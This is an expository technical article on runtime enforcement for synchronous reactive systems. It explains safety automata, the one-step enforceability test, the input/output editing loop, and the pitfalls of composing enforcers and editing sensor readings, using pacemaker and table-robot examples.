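# Compositional runtime enforcement of multiple properties in synchronous reactive systems

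## What an enforcer does in a reactive system

Runtime enforcement keeps a program within stated rules while it runs. A component called an enforcer sits between the program and its environment, observes what passes between them, and changes anything that would break a rule. It needs access only to the program's inputs and outputs, not its code. Runtime enforcement supplements the checks engineers make before deployment. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using it: complete verification of an autonomous system is often infeasible, tests rely on simplified models, and even a system proved correct can fail once its environment departs from the proof's assumptions. Compositional runtime enforcement handles several rules at once by combining a separate enforcer for each rule so that all the rules hold together.

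### Programs that run in ticks

A reactive system exchanges signals with its environment for as long as it is switched on, rather than computing a result and stopping. For example, a cardiac pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly by sensing the heart's own pulses and adding a stimulus when needed. Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, reduces this exchange to four signals. The heart produces AS, a sensed beat in the atrium (an upper chamber), and VS, a sensed beat in the ventricle (a lower chamber). The pacemaker produces AP and VP, pacing pulses to the atrium and the ventricle. It must keep certain timing relations among these four signals.

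Engineers often write such controllers in synchronous languages such as Esterel, Lustre and Signal. *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later* (Benveniste, Caspi et al., 2003) describes a synchronous program as an endless sequence of atomic reactions, with time divided into discrete instants, and lists flight control and anti-skid equipment in cars as typical uses. In each reaction, called a tick, the program reads all its inputs, computes, and emits all its outputs. The theory treats the outputs as simultaneous with the inputs. No physical computer is that fast, but the model is accurate enough if each reaction finishes before the next one is due.

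An event is the pair of inputs and outputs from one tick. *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) writes it as (x, y), where the bit strings x and y are the inputs and outputs. For the pacemaker, (10, 01) is a tick in which an atrial beat arrived, no ventricular beat arrived, and the pacemaker paced only the ventricle. Two inputs and two outputs allow 4 × 4 = 16 events. A run of the program is a sequence of events, and a property is the set of sequences that a rule permits.

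Most of the theory concerns safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of ticks, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Every prefix of an allowed run is therefore also allowed. "AP and VP never occur in the same tick" is a safety property. "Every ventricular beat is eventually followed by another" is not, because the next beat might still come, however long the pause has lasted. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the rule requires a new ventricular beat within 50 ticks of the last, the fiftieth tick without one violates it permanently. Roop's list of rules for a healthy paced heart includes one of this form.

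### Monitoring and enforcing

A monitor reads events and outputs verdicts. Roop describes one for pacemaker patients, a wearable device that reads the electrocardiogram, checks five timing rules and sounds an alarm when the heart's rhythm violates one of them. Its verdict on a rule is "true" or "false" when no continuation of the run could change the answer, and "currently true" or "currently false" otherwise. A safety property never gets the verdict "currently false", because a violation is final. The device does not communicate with the pacemaker, so the pacemaker needs no modification or new certification, and there is no extra wireless link to attack.

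But *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) points out that an attack on the device can succeed before anyone acts on an alarm. An enforcer instead takes in events and outputs events that satisfy the property.

In the design by Pinisetty and colleagues, inputs from the environment pass through the enforcer before reaching the program, and the program's outputs pass through it again before reaching the environment. Their case study couples a pacemaker to a simulated faulty heart and requires that atrial and ventricular signals not arrive together and that the pacemaker not pace both chambers together.

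1. The inputs AS and VS arrive together, so x = 11.
2. The enforcer finds that 11 breaks the rule on inputs and puts a permitted value in its place, say 10.
3. The program runs once, on 10, and returns y = 11, a pulse to each chamber.
4. The enforcer finds that 11 breaks the rule on outputs and replaces it with, say, 01.
5. The heart receives 01. The event for this tick is (10, 01), and the enforcer carries that event, not the original one, into its record of the run.

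If the inputs and outputs had been acceptable, the enforcer would have passed both through unchanged. The enforcer has to handle the inputs first because the program computes its outputs from the edited inputs. Some properties relate inputs to outputs, for example by forbidding a ventricular pulse in a tick that already has a sensed ventricular beat. Pinisetty and colleagues note that separate enforcers for inputs and outputs cannot uphold a property of this kind.

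Nearly all work on enforcement requires soundness and transparency. Soundness means that the events leaving the enforcer satisfy the property. Transparency means that the enforcer changes nothing when no change is needed. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, explain that soundness alone is too weak because a mechanism could achieve it by ignoring the program and always outputting the same harmless sequence. For example, an enforcer that blocked every pulse from a pacemaker would prevent two pulses at once, but it would also leave the patient without pacing.

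### From halting a program to editing its events

The theory of runtime enforcement began in computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. He modelled them as automata that run alongside the program. One of his examples forbids sending messages after the program has read a file. The automaton moves to a second state when the program first reads a file. That state has no transition for a send, so the mechanism terminates the program if it tries to send a message. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, and showed that they cannot enforce all of them, for reasons that are directly relevant to reactive systems.

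Ligatti and colleagues treated the enforcement mechanism as a transformer of the program's sequence of actions, which lets it do more than halt the program. They distinguished four kinds of automata: truncation automata can only halt the program; suppression automata can also drop single actions; insertion automata can halt the program or add actions; and edit automata can do all of these. An edit automaton can also postpone an action by suppressing it now and inserting it later.

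Another line of work relies mainly on postponing events. Falcone, Mounier and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Enforcement Monitors*, gave the enforcer a memory where it can store events until it is safe to release them. In an example from slides by Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), the property accepts a run of letters only once an exclamation mark has closed it. The enforcer stores the letters a, b and c as they arrive and outputs nothing. When the exclamation mark arrives, the stored sequence satisfies the property, and the enforcer releases all four symbols in their original order. This is not a safety property, since the prefixes of an accepted sequence are not acceptable by themselves. An enforcer with a memory can therefore handle rules that a mechanism that only halts cannot.

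In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields, which correct a reactive system's wrong outputs immediately, without knowing what comes next. Shields do not change the inputs. Pinisetty and colleagues regarded this as a gap, because the environment can also be at fault, and their two-way enforcer corrects inputs as well as outputs.

### Why a pacemaker cannot wait

Schneider had already observed that halting a program does not enforce every safety property. One example is the policy that no user may go without a shared resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. Terminating the program does not enforce this policy, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Termination does work if the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, because a stopped program takes no more steps. A pacemaker with a rule that sets a maximum pause between beats is like the policy that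 counts seconds. The heart does not stop with the controller, so shutting down the pacemaker is the quickest way to break the rule.

Delaying events fails for a related reason. A pacing pulse belongs to a particular moment of the heart's cycle, and the same pulse half a second later may be useless or harmful. Holding back a pulse to see how the run continues also changes the continuation, because what the heart does in the next tick depends on whether it received a pulse in this one. Nor does waiting help with a safety property, since no later event can repair the violation if a stored event violates it. An enforcer that can only store and release events would then stay silent for the rest of the run, which for the patient is the same as halting.

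Ligatti and colleagues define precise enforcement, in which the mechanism must output each action of a valid run before it processes the next. They recommend this standard wherever a delay would change the meaning of the program. Work on synchronous enforcers makes it a fixed requirement that the enforcer output one event for each input event, in the same tick. In later work, *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against STL* (Su, 2025) rules out both delaying a reaction and terminating the system, and Sarwar and colleagues call buffering and delaying unsuitable for reactive systems. Sarwar and colleagues' own enforcer for a car's cruise control does postpone some commands, but it still produces an output in every tick. When the controller issues an acceleration command at one second and the car is still too close to the one in front, the enforcer outputs a "no change" command on time and starts the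 acceleration at 1.29 seconds.

This history produced two families of enforcer, and the difference between them affects how they combine. A buffering enforcer may hold events back and release them later, but it does not rewrite them, so its output is always a prefix of its input. An editing enforcer must respond within the same tick. It may replace an event but cannot delay or drop it, so its output always has the same length as its input but may differ from it at any position. (Edit automata, as Ligatti and colleagues define them, are less restricted because they can lengthen or shorten the sequence.) Synchronous programs need editing enforcers, but much of the theory of composition was developed around buffering ones.

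### The composition question

Suppose a designer has several properties and a sound, transparent enforcer for each. The conjunction of these properties holds exactly when all of them hold. Can the designer connect the enforcers, in a chain or side by side, to form a sound and transparent enforcer for the conjunction?

Schneider showed in a few lines that several mechanisms that halt a program, used in tandem, enforce the conjunction of their policies. Each mechanism only rules executions out, and ruling out more executions cannot violate a safety property. Schneider also remarked that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from terminating the program. That is reasonable when considering what a single mechanism can enforce, but it does not hold for combinations, because a replacement creates a run that the program did not produce and that the other enforcers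 may not have checked.

Running enforcers in series can violate a property, as the pacemaker shows. Suppose one enforcer forbids AP and VP in the same tick, and a second, placed after it, requires a ventricular beat, sensed or paced, within 50 ticks of the last. In the fiftieth tick, no beat is sensed and the pacemaker emits both pulses. The first enforcer removes VP. The second receives an event with no ventricular beat at the deadline, so it restores VP. If it leaves AP in place, both pulses go out together, which breaks the first rule, even though each enforcer worked correctly and VP alone would have satisfied both rules.

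One way around the problem is to build a single enforcer for all the properties from the start, called a monolithic enforcer, but it can become very large. A designer first writes each property as a safety automaton, a finite-state machine whose current location records the run's status with respect to that property. A monolithic enforcer has to track every combination of these locations. Ten properties with four non-violating locations each can produce 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million, while ten separate automata have forty such locations in total. Many combinations may be unreachable in practice, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of properties.

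The other difficulty is that new properties come up as a system gains capabilities, and a monolithic enforcer would then need rebuilding each time, as Srinivas Pinisetty and co-authors observe in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (2022). Schneider had argued for small policies for other reasons. A single large policy is hard to understand, whereas a collection of simple ones lets the designer enforce each with a different mechanism, placed in the component that the policy concerns. Enforcing that policy then requires trusting only that component.

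*Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty and Tripakis, 2016) addressed this question before the synchronous enforcers of 2017 were published. The answer is now largely known for buffering enforcers. The 2022 paper contains a proof that one form of parallel composition works for every regular property (one that a finite automaton can recognise), while chains work only for some classes of properties. The proof relies on the fact that a buffering enforcer's output is always a prefix of its input, which is not true of an editing enforcer once it replaces an event.

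## Stating one property and checking that it can be enforced

An enforcer must track its property tick by tick, so Pinisetty and colleagues express the property as a safety automaton. A designer can also use the automaton to check, before the system runs, whether any enforcer for the property can exist.

### A property as a safety automaton

A safety automaton has a finite set of locations, a set of possible events, and transitions that each lead from one location to another on one event. Every run starts in the initial location, q₀. The violating location, qᵥ, has no transitions leading out of it. The automaton accepts any run that ends anywhere except qᵥ. Since a run that enters qᵥ can never leave, the automaton also accepts every prefix of an accepted run, as a safety property requires.

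The running example of Pinisetty and colleagues has two inputs, A and B, and one output, R. The property is that A and B never occur in the same tick, and neither do B and R. This rule doesn't depend on earlier ticks, so the automaton needs only q₀ and qᵥ. Of the eight events, (11, 0), (11, 1) and (01, 1) lead from q₀ to qᵥ, and the other five lead back to q₀. A rule that depends on earlier ticks needs more locations. For example, the rule that a ventricular beat must come within 50 ticks of the last one needs 50 non-violating locations, one for each count of ticks without a beat, from 0 to 49.

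Programmers who use synchronous languages already write properties in much the same way, as observers. An observer is a small program that runs beside the main one and emits a signal when it detects a violation. The 2016 slides by Pinisetty and colleagues include an Esterel observer for the rule that AS and VS never arrive together. It emits "beatViolation" in any tick where both signals are present.

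The theory assumes that the automaton is deterministic and complete, meaning that each location has exactly one transition for each event. If a designer's automaton does not meet this condition, Pinisetty and colleagues convert it first. They also remove any location that no run can reach, which matters for the proof below.

### The input projection

The enforcer handles the input first, so it must check whether an input is acceptable on its own. It does this with the input projection, which is the same automaton with the outputs erased, so a transition on (x, y) becomes a transition on x. For the running example, the transitions from q₀ are as follows.

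| Input (A, B) | With R absent | With R present | In the input projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | q₀ | q₀ | q₀ |
| 10 | q₀ | q₀ | q₀ |
| 01 | q₀ | qᵥ | q₀ or qᵥ |
| 11 | qᵥ | qᵥ | qᵥ |

The original automaton is deterministic because (01, 0) and (01, 1) are different events. The projection removes the outputs, so both events become 01 and q₀ has two transitions on 01, one back to q₀ and one to qᵥ. Which one applies depends on an output that does not exist yet.

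The enforcer allows an input if at least one of its transitions in the projection avoids qᵥ. This is enough because every transition in the projection comes from a transition on a complete event, so every allowed input has an output that completes it safely. From q₀, the allowed inputs are 00, 10 and 01. If the program responds to 01 by emitting R, the enforcer can still remove R. No output makes 11 acceptable, so the enforcer has to replace that input before the program runs.

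Some properties never require the enforcer to change the inputs. In the slides' example, the only rule is that B and R never occur together, and the system has a second output, W. Every input has a safe output because leaving out R always works, so the enforcer edits only outputs.

When the automaton has several non-violating locations, the enforcer must look up the allowed inputs from the location that the complete events have led to, because the inputs alone may not determine that location. For example, suppose B must be absent in the tick after R, and the first input is 00. If the program responds by emitting R, B is forbidden in the next tick. Otherwise, B is allowed. The input history is the same in both cases, so an enforcer that tracked only inputs might let B through after R, and then no output could prevent the violation.

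### The enforceability condition

A property is enforceable if it has an enforcer that is sound, transparent, instantaneous (it releases one event for each event it receives), causal (it settles the input before the output) and monotonic (it never takes back what it has released). Transparency here applies at each tick. If the events released so far, followed by the new event, satisfy the property, the enforcer releases the new event unchanged, even if it has edited earlier ones.

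Pinisetty and colleagues proved that a property is enforceable exactly when, for every location q ≠ qᵥ, at least one event (x, y) leads from q to a location q′ ≠ qᵥ. A location q ≠ qᵥ with no such event is called a blocking location. The condition is easy to check by looking for one such event from each location other than qᵥ. The running example satisfies the condition because q₀ has five such events.

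To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose no location is blocking. The enforcer starts in q₀, which is not the violating location. At least one safe event (x, y) leads out of q₀, so the set of allowed inputs contains x. For every allowed input, some output makes the event safe. The enforcer can therefore release an event that leads to a non-violating location, and by induction on the number of ticks, it can do so in every tick. It changes an input or output only when that part is unacceptable, so events that are already safe pass through unchanged.

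For the other direction, suppose an enforcer exists even though some location q is blocking. Every location in the automaton is reachable, so some run leads from q₀ to q. This run satisfies the property, so by transparency the enforcer must pass it through unchanged. When the next event arrives, releasing any event leads to qᵥ, which violates soundness, and releasing nothing violates instantaneity, so no such enforcer exists.

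The second half of the proof depends on transparency, because an enforcer that was free to edit acceptable events could have steered the run away from q earlier. A designer can get the same effect without violating transparency by changing the property.

### Removing blocking locations

Pinisetty and colleagues give two examples of properties that fail the test, both for a system with one input, A, and one output, B. In the first, every event leads from q₀ to q₁, and every event leads from q₁ to qᵥ, so the property permits runs of at most one tick. If the program's run begins (1, 1), (1, 0), the enforcer has to let the first event through, and then no edit of the second can keep the run out of qᵥ. A mechanism that halts the program, of the kind Schneider studied, could enforce this property by stopping after the first tick, but an editing enforcer has to keep responding.

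In the second property, the first event decides everything:

- (0, 0) leads to q₁, where every later event is acceptable;
- (1, 1) leads to q₂, from which every event leads to qᵥ;
- (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead directly to qᵥ.

This property is not enforceable either, since a program that starts with (1, 1) takes the run into q₂. But here the designer can delete q₂ and redirect the transition on (1, 1) to qᵥ. The new property requires the first event to be (0, 0), and it passes the test. If the environment supplies A in the first tick, the enforcer changes the input to 0, runs the program, and removes B from the output if necessary.

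The enforcer is transparent only for the new property, so it will replace (1, 1) in the first tick even though the original property permitted that event. The repair rules out no other run that the original property allowed, because every longer run that starts with (1, 1) already violated it.

An extended version of the paper by Pinisetty and colleagues gives the general procedure in full:

1. Look for a blocking location. If there is none, return the automaton as it stands.
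2. If q₀ is blocking, stop and report that the property cannot be repaired.
3. Otherwise, merge the blocking location with qᵥ, so that every transition that led to it now leads to qᵥ.
4. Return to step 1, because the redirected transitions may have made another location blocking.

Each round removes a location, so the procedure always ends. In the first example, it merges q₁ with qᵥ. All events from q₀ now lead to qᵥ, so q₀ is blocking too, and the procedure fails. In the second example, it removes q₂ and stops, because q₀ still has the event (0, 0).

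The procedure keeps a location exactly when some safe run can continue from it forever. It fails when the property permits no endless run. With finitely many locations, the runs such a property permits have a maximum length, so editing cannot enforce it in a system that has to keep running.

The procedure returns the most permissive enforceable version of the original property. In an enforceable property, every permitted run has a permitted continuation in the next tick, and so on without end. Any enforceable property stricter than the original therefore contains only runs that the procedure keeps.

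The full version of the procedure is a better guide for implementation than the summary in the paper's main text. The summary gives two stopping conditions, and neither covers the case where only q₀ and qᵥ remain but q₀ still has a safe event back to itself. That case counts as a success, and the running example with A, B and R has this form.

### Why looking one step ahead is enough

This simple test settles whether an editing enforcer can keep a property satisfied indefinitely, because the enforcer controls the whole event. The environment proposes an input and the program proposes an output, but the enforcer can replace both. It can therefore take a safe event whenever the current location has one. If every non-violating location has a safe event, any step to a non-violating location leaves the enforcer with another safe event to take, so it does not need to look further ahead.

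If the enforcer could change only outputs, the test would have to be stricter and require a safe output for every possible input, instead of one safe event overall. The running example would fail because no output makes the input 11 acceptable, but the rule that B and R never occur together would still pass. Removal would also become harder, since an input could lead the run towards a location where the next input has no safe output. Designers of shields have the same problem and solve it as a game against the environment.

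Sarwar and colleagues use the same one-step condition for a cruise-control enforcer that changes only outputs. It works there because the events in their automaton are all commands to the car, and none are inputs. Their example also assumes that the car in front holds a constant speed.

The enforcer's control over inputs is also limited. In *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022) studied enforcers for systems that exchange messages, and argued that inputs are harder to enforce than outputs because the environment starts them. An enforcer can accept a message and withhold it from the system, but from the environment's side the message has been delivered. Similarly, the enforcer can erase AS from the event that the pacemaker receives, but the atrium has still contracted. The theorem guarantees that the edited record satisfies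 the property, but whether the physical world also does depends on how the designer wrote the rule.

### Mistakes in writing a property

The most serious mistake is to write a rule that the enforcer can satisfy by falsifying a sensor reading. Suppose a designer wants the ventricle to beat at least once every 50 ticks and writes the rule using only VS, the sensed beat. In the fiftieth tick without a beat, every input that lacks VS leads to a violation, so the enforcer must report a beat that never happened. The pacemaker may then withhold a pulse the patient needs. The enforceability test does not catch this mistake because the automaton has no blocking location. If the rule accepts either VS or VP, an input without VS remains allowed, and the enforcer satisfies the rule by adding a pacing pulse.

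A published policy has the same feature. PRETgroup's *easy-rte*, a tool that compiles written rules into enforcers, comes with an example in which a robot drives on a table whose coordinates run from −10 to 10. One rule treats any sensed position outside that range as a violation. If the robot really is at 12, the enforcer will give the controller some position on the table instead. Other rules stop the robot from driving over the edge, but they use the sensed position, so if the enforcer substituted 0 for 12, they would allow a command to drive further out.

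The designer can find this mistake by listing, for each location, the inputs outside the allowed set, all of which the enforcer will overwrite, and asking what each would mean if it were true. Overwriting makes sense when the reading is probably wrong, and Pinisetty and colleagues justify editing inputs partly because sensors may fail or come under attack. If the reading could well be right, the rule should constrain the program's response instead.

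Removing blocking locations can hide a contradiction in the rules. If one clause requires R in the tick after A and another mistakenly forbids it, the location that follows A is blocking. The procedure removes that location and treats A as the violation. The repaired automaton passes the test, but the enforcer then deletes every A. Comparing the allowed sets before and after removal reveals the problem, because A has been removed from them.

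Forgetting a transition has a similar effect. If a location has no transition for some event, the automaton does not accept runs that continue with that event, so completing the automaton without changing its meaning requires adding a transition to qᵥ. The enforcer may then edit harmless events. If a designer gives a final location such as "treatment finished" no outgoing transitions, the location is blocking, and in this case the enforceability test does report the problem.

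Overlapping conditions are harder to notice. Another example from PRETgroup requires an output B within five ticks of an input A. While B is pending, one transition leads to safety whenever B arrives without A, and another leads to violation whenever the tick counter has reached 5. If B arrives when the counter is at 5, both apply. Under the definition of acceptance given above, one safe path is enough, so B is permitted. If the violation took priority instead, nothing would be safe once the counter reached 5, because B and silence would both be violations and a second A is forbidden anyway. The location would become blocking, and removing it would make the deadline one tick earlier. It is better to restrict the violating transition to ticks without B.

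A rule can also be too weak for the enforcer to do anything. "Every A is eventually followed by R" needs a deadline, like the earlier rule about ventricular beats. Without one, an automaton that correctly represents the rule never enters the violating location qᵥ, so the rule passes the enforceability test trivially and the enforcer never edits an event. A violating location that no transition reaches is a sign of this problem.

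## Building an enforcer that edits inputs and outputs

If a property passes the enforceability test, a short loop that runs once per tick can enforce it. Pinisetty and colleagues set out five requirements for an editing enforcer and proved that their loop meets all of them.

### The five requirements

The enforcer is modeled as a function E that takes σ, the sequence of events it has received, and returns E(σ), the sequence it has released. In each received event (x, y), x is the environment's input and y is the program's output. The dot in σ · (x, y) adds an event to the end of a sequence, σ ⊨ φ means that σ satisfies the property φ, and σ ≼ σ′ means that σ is a prefix of σ′. The requirements apply to all sequences and all events.

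- Soundness: E(σ) ⊨ φ. Whatever arrives, the released sequence satisfies the property.
- Monotonicity: if σ ≼ σ′, then E(σ) ≼ E(σ′). The enforcer can add to what it has released but cannot take anything back.
- Instantaneity: |E(σ)| = |σ|. The enforcer releases one event for each event it receives, so it cannot delay, drop or insert events.
- Transparency: if E(σ) · (x, y) ⊨ φ, then E(σ · (x, y)) = E(σ) · (x, y). If the new event is acceptable after everything released so far, the enforcer passes it on unchanged.
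- Causality: E(σ · (x, y)) = E(σ) · (x′, y′), where x′ is an allowed input after E(σ) and y′ is an allowed output for x′. The enforcer settles the input first and the output second.

Monotonicity and instantaneity require the enforcer to add exactly one event to its released sequence for each new event it receives. Soundness requires the added event to be safe. These three requirements already imply the causality formula, because any safe event consists of an allowed input and an output allowed with it. Causality also requires the enforcer to fix x′ before the program produces y, but Pinisetty and colleagues state this order only in words. A formula for it would have to require x′ to be the same for every possible y.

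### Why transparency applies to every event

A weaker version of transparency would only require the enforcer to leave correct runs alone: if σ ⊨ φ, then E(σ) = σ. Full transparency implies this. Every prefix of a correct run is correct, so in each tick the enforcer has released exactly what it received and must pass on the next event too. (The 2017 paper prints the premise of the weaker condition as E(σ) ⊨ φ, apparently by mistake. Every sound enforcer satisfies that premise, so no sound enforcer could ever edit anything.)

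The weaker condition does not imply transparency. Pinisetty and colleagues show this with the running example, in which B never occurs together with A or R. The last row of the table comes from the extended version of their paper.

| Events received | Events released | Leaves correct runs alone | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, 1) | yes | yes |
| (10, 1) · (11, 1) | (10, 1) · (10, 1) | yes | yes |
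| (10, 1) · (11, 1) · (01, 0) | (10, 1) · (10, 1) · (10, 0) | yes | no |
| (10, 1) · (11, 1) · (01, 0) | (10, 1) · (10, 1) · (01, 0) | yes | yes |

The second event contains both A and B, so the enforcer has to edit it. The third event, (01, 0), is harmless, but the enforcer in the third row changes it anyway. The weaker condition permits this because the received run violated the safety property at the second event. A run can't become correct again after such a violation, so the condition no longer restricts the enforcer. A pacemaker enforcer could satisfy it by passing everything through until the first error and then blocking every pulse forever. Under transparency, the new event is instead checked against the released sequence, which is always correct, so the requirement applies in every tick.

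Aceto and colleagues found the same gap for systems that exchange messages. In one example, a server should answer each request once and then send a log entry, but it sometimes answers twice. A monitor that never interferes with correct servers could still remove the second answer and then suppress everything else the server sends, including the log entry. They therefore require "eventual transparency", which means the monitor must stop interfering once the server's remaining behaviour can no longer break the property. Transparency for every event is stricter in one respect, because it protects a harmless event even if the program will go wrong again later.

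### The editing loop

The enforcer uses two allowed sets, which it gets from the safety automaton. I(q) is the set of inputs allowed from location q. O(q, x′) is the set of outputs that, combined with the input x′, lead from q to a location other than qᵥ. The enforcer starts in q₀ and repeats these steps in every tick:

1. Read the input x.
2. If x is in I(q), set x′ = x. Otherwise, choose x′ from I(q).
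3. Run the program once on x′.
4. Read the program's output y.
5. If y is in O(q, x′), set y′ = y. Otherwise, choose y′ from O(q, x′).
6. Release (x′, y′).
7. Move to the location that (x′, y′) leads to from q.

If a property is enforceable, the enforcer always has at least one option in steps 2 and 5. But it must choose x′ before the program produces y. The program runs only once per tick, so the enforcer cannot try several inputs and keep the one with the best result.

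An example needs a property that depends on earlier ticks, so we add to the running example the rule that B must be absent in the tick after R. The automaton now has two non-violating locations, q₀ and q₁. A run starts in q₀, goes to q₁ after a tick with R, and returns to q₀ after a tick without R. The allowed inputs are 00, 10 and 01 from q₀, but only 00 and 10 from q₁. R must be absent if the input is 01, and may be present or absent with the other allowed inputs. We assume the enforcer edits by removing as few signals as possible, and removes B when it could remove either A or B.

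| Tick | Location | x | x′ | y | y′ | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q₀ | 01 | 01 | 1 | 0 | q₀ |
| 2 | q₀ | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | q₁ |
| 3 | q₁ | 01 | 00 | 0 | 0 | q₀ |
| 4 | q₀ | 01 | 01 | 0 | 0 | q₀ |
| 5 | q₀ | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | q₁ |

The input 01 arrives three times, and the enforcer treats it differently each time. In tick 1, the input is acceptable, but the program responds with R, so the enforcer removes R. In tick 3, the enforcer removes B before the program runs, because the previous tick contained R. In tick 4, the enforcer changes nothing.

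The enforcer stays in q₀ after tick 1 because the R that the program emitted never reached the environment. If the enforcer had tracked the program's original output, it would have moved to q₁ and treated B as forbidden in tick 2, even if B had arrived alone.

Pinisetty and colleagues prove the loop correct by induction on the number of ticks. They consider four cases for each tick: the enforcer edits nothing, only the output, only the input, or both. The proof holds for any choice from the allowed sets, so the designer can decide how the enforcer chooses.

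### Choosing among safe edits

When 11 arrives in the original running example, the enforcer can replace it with 00, 10 or 01. The published algorithm leaves this choice open, and the extended version describes it as random. Pinisetty and colleagues point out that an enforcer for a synchronous program should be deterministic. With random edits, engineers could not reliably reproduce a fault by replaying the inputs that led to it.

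The solution is to choose the edits before the system runs and store them in two tables. The input table has one entry for each location, so its size is |Q|, the number of locations. The output table has one entry for each pair of location and edited input, so its size is |Q| × |Σ_I|, where Σ_I is the set of possible inputs. For the rule that a ventricular beat must come within 50 ticks of the last, the automaton has 51 locations, including qᵥ. The pacemaker has four possible inputs, so the input table needs at most 51 entries and the output table at most 204. Each additional Boolean input doubles the size of the output table, so a controller with 20 such inputs would need about a million output entries per location.

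Storing only one replacement input per location can also cause unnecessary changes. In location q₁ of the example above, the enforcer has to edit both 01 and 11. If the stored replacement is 10, the enforcer replaces a lone B with an A that never arrived. If it is 00, the enforcer needlessly deletes A from 11. Storing a replacement for each pair of location and received input avoids both problems but makes the input table as large as the output table.

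The enforcer can also choose the nearest safe event. For Boolean signals, the distance between two events can be the number of signals that differ. From 11, both 10 and 01 are one change away, while 00 is two changes away. An enforcer can meet the five requirements without choosing the nearest event. Pinisetty and colleagues describe their edits as minimal, but their definition only rules out editing safe events, so the enforcer may still replace 11 with 00. Su, by contrast, aims for minimal modification when enforcing rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for describing how continuous signals behave over time.

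Choosing edits by distance alone can leave ties, like the one between 10 and 01. It also gives every signal equal weight, although losing a ventricular pulse may matter much more to a patient than losing an atrial one. The nearest input may also lead to more editing later in the tick. For example, if the enforcer replaces 11 with 01 and the program then emits R, the enforcer must remove R as well, whereas it could keep R if it had chosen 10.

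Aceto and colleagues count changes over a whole run instead. They compare three monitors for the server on a faulty run. The first blocks the server from the start and scores 5. The second lets the first request through, then blocks everything else, and scores 4. The third intervenes only against an extra request and an extra answer, and scores 2.

Sometimes the designer already knows the right correction and can write it into the policy. In PRETgroup's policy for the robot on a table, the controller outputs a drive command for each axis, and the motors burn out if a command is anything other than −1, 0 or 1. PRETgroup's tool works out a correction for this rule by itself. If the y-axis command is below −1, the enforcer sends −1. For the rules against driving over the edge, the policy includes the designer's correction, which sets the command for the relevant axis to 0.

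A correction that satisfies one rule can break another. Suppose the robot is at x = 10, the edge of the table, and the controller sends the command 5. Reducing the command to 1 protects the motors but drives the robot off the table. Only 0 and −1 satisfy both rules, so the enforcer has to choose one of them. When each rule has its own enforcer, no single enforcer has the information to work out which commands satisfy every rule.

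### Why two one-way enforcers are not enough

The simpler design of one enforcer for inputs and another for outputs fails for the rule that B and R never occur together. When the input 01 arrives, the input enforcer has to pass it on because (01, 0) is a safe event. If the program then emits R, the output enforcer has to pass that on too, because it has no access to the input and (00, 1) is also safe. The released event is (01, 1), which violates the rule. Always deleting B or always deleting R would prevent this, but it would also edit safe events and so violate transparency.

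The same problem arises whenever a rule links inputs to outputs. Separate enforcers permit every combination of an input that one accepts and an output that the other accepts. The running example has three allowed inputs and two possible outputs, which gives six combinations, but only five are safe. Separate enforcers can be both sound and transparent only if every such combination is safe. Even then, each must track the current location, which may depend on signals that only the other receives. The editing loop avoids these problems because its output step uses the edited input and both steps use the same location.

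### What editing a sensor reading achieves

The main objection to editing inputs is that soundness applies only to the edited trace, as the erased atrial beat illustrated. A rule that concerns only outputs also holds in the environment, because the environment receives the edited outputs. But only the program receives the edited inputs, so the pairs (x′, y′) satisfy the property, while the pairs that actually occurred in the environment, (x, y′), may not.

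Tick 2 of the example shows how this can cause harm. A and B arrived together, the enforcer removed B, and the program then emitted R. The released event (10, 1) is safe, but if the reading was correct, B and R occurred together in the environment, which the property forbids. If A and B are sensed beats in the atrium and ventricle, and R is a pacing pulse to the ventricle, then the pacemaker has paced a ventricle that was already beating.

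If the enforcer had removed A instead, the program would have received 01, and the enforcer would have removed R. Both edits change one signal and satisfy the theorem, but only removing A prevents the unwanted pulse when both readings are true. When several edits are possible, the designer should therefore prefer those that keep the inputs restricting dangerous outputs.

The argument for editing inputs is that sensors can fail or be attacked, and when a reading is false, the edited trace may be more accurate than the original. Pearce, Pinisetty and colleagues (2020) warn in *Smart I/O Modules for Mitigating Cyber-Physical Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that erratic behaviour in parts of a power grid could cause physical damage and deaths. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* proposes custom hardware for each patient to ensure a safe minimum quality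 of service at all times. This aim concerns the pacemaker's output to the patient, which the enforcer controls.

The protection that input editing gives depends on the kind of input. In the robot policy, one input is the position the robot is told to drive to. The enforcer can change a request for x = 15 to x = 10 without giving the controller false information, because a request is an instruction, not a measurement. In PRETgroup's demonstration, the requested position is off the table and the controller's commands are too large, but the enforcer keeps both within the rules and the robot completes its drive.

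Editing the robot's sensed position is riskier because it is a measurement. Replacing a reading of 12 with 10 is safer than replacing it with 0, because at 10 the edge rule blocks every outward command. A robot that is really at 9 therefore stays on the table. But if the robot really is at 12, the controller receives no sign that it has left the table.

The enforcer does not edit a false reading that satisfies the policy. If an attacker makes the sensor report 5 when the robot is at 10, the enforcer passes the reading on and then permits the command 1, which takes the robot over the edge. A policy that compared each reading with the previous one could rule out a jump from 10 to 5, since the robot moves at most one unit per tick. But an attacker could still get past this check by changing the reading gradually.

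Deleting the rule on sensed positions is not enough to restrict the command instead of the reading. The edge rule still requires the sensed position plus the command to be at most 10. From 12, even the command −1 gives 11, so no command is safe and the editing loop would still replace the input. A better edge rule would forbid positive commands whenever the sensed position is 10 or more. The controller could then receive the true reading and drive the robot back.

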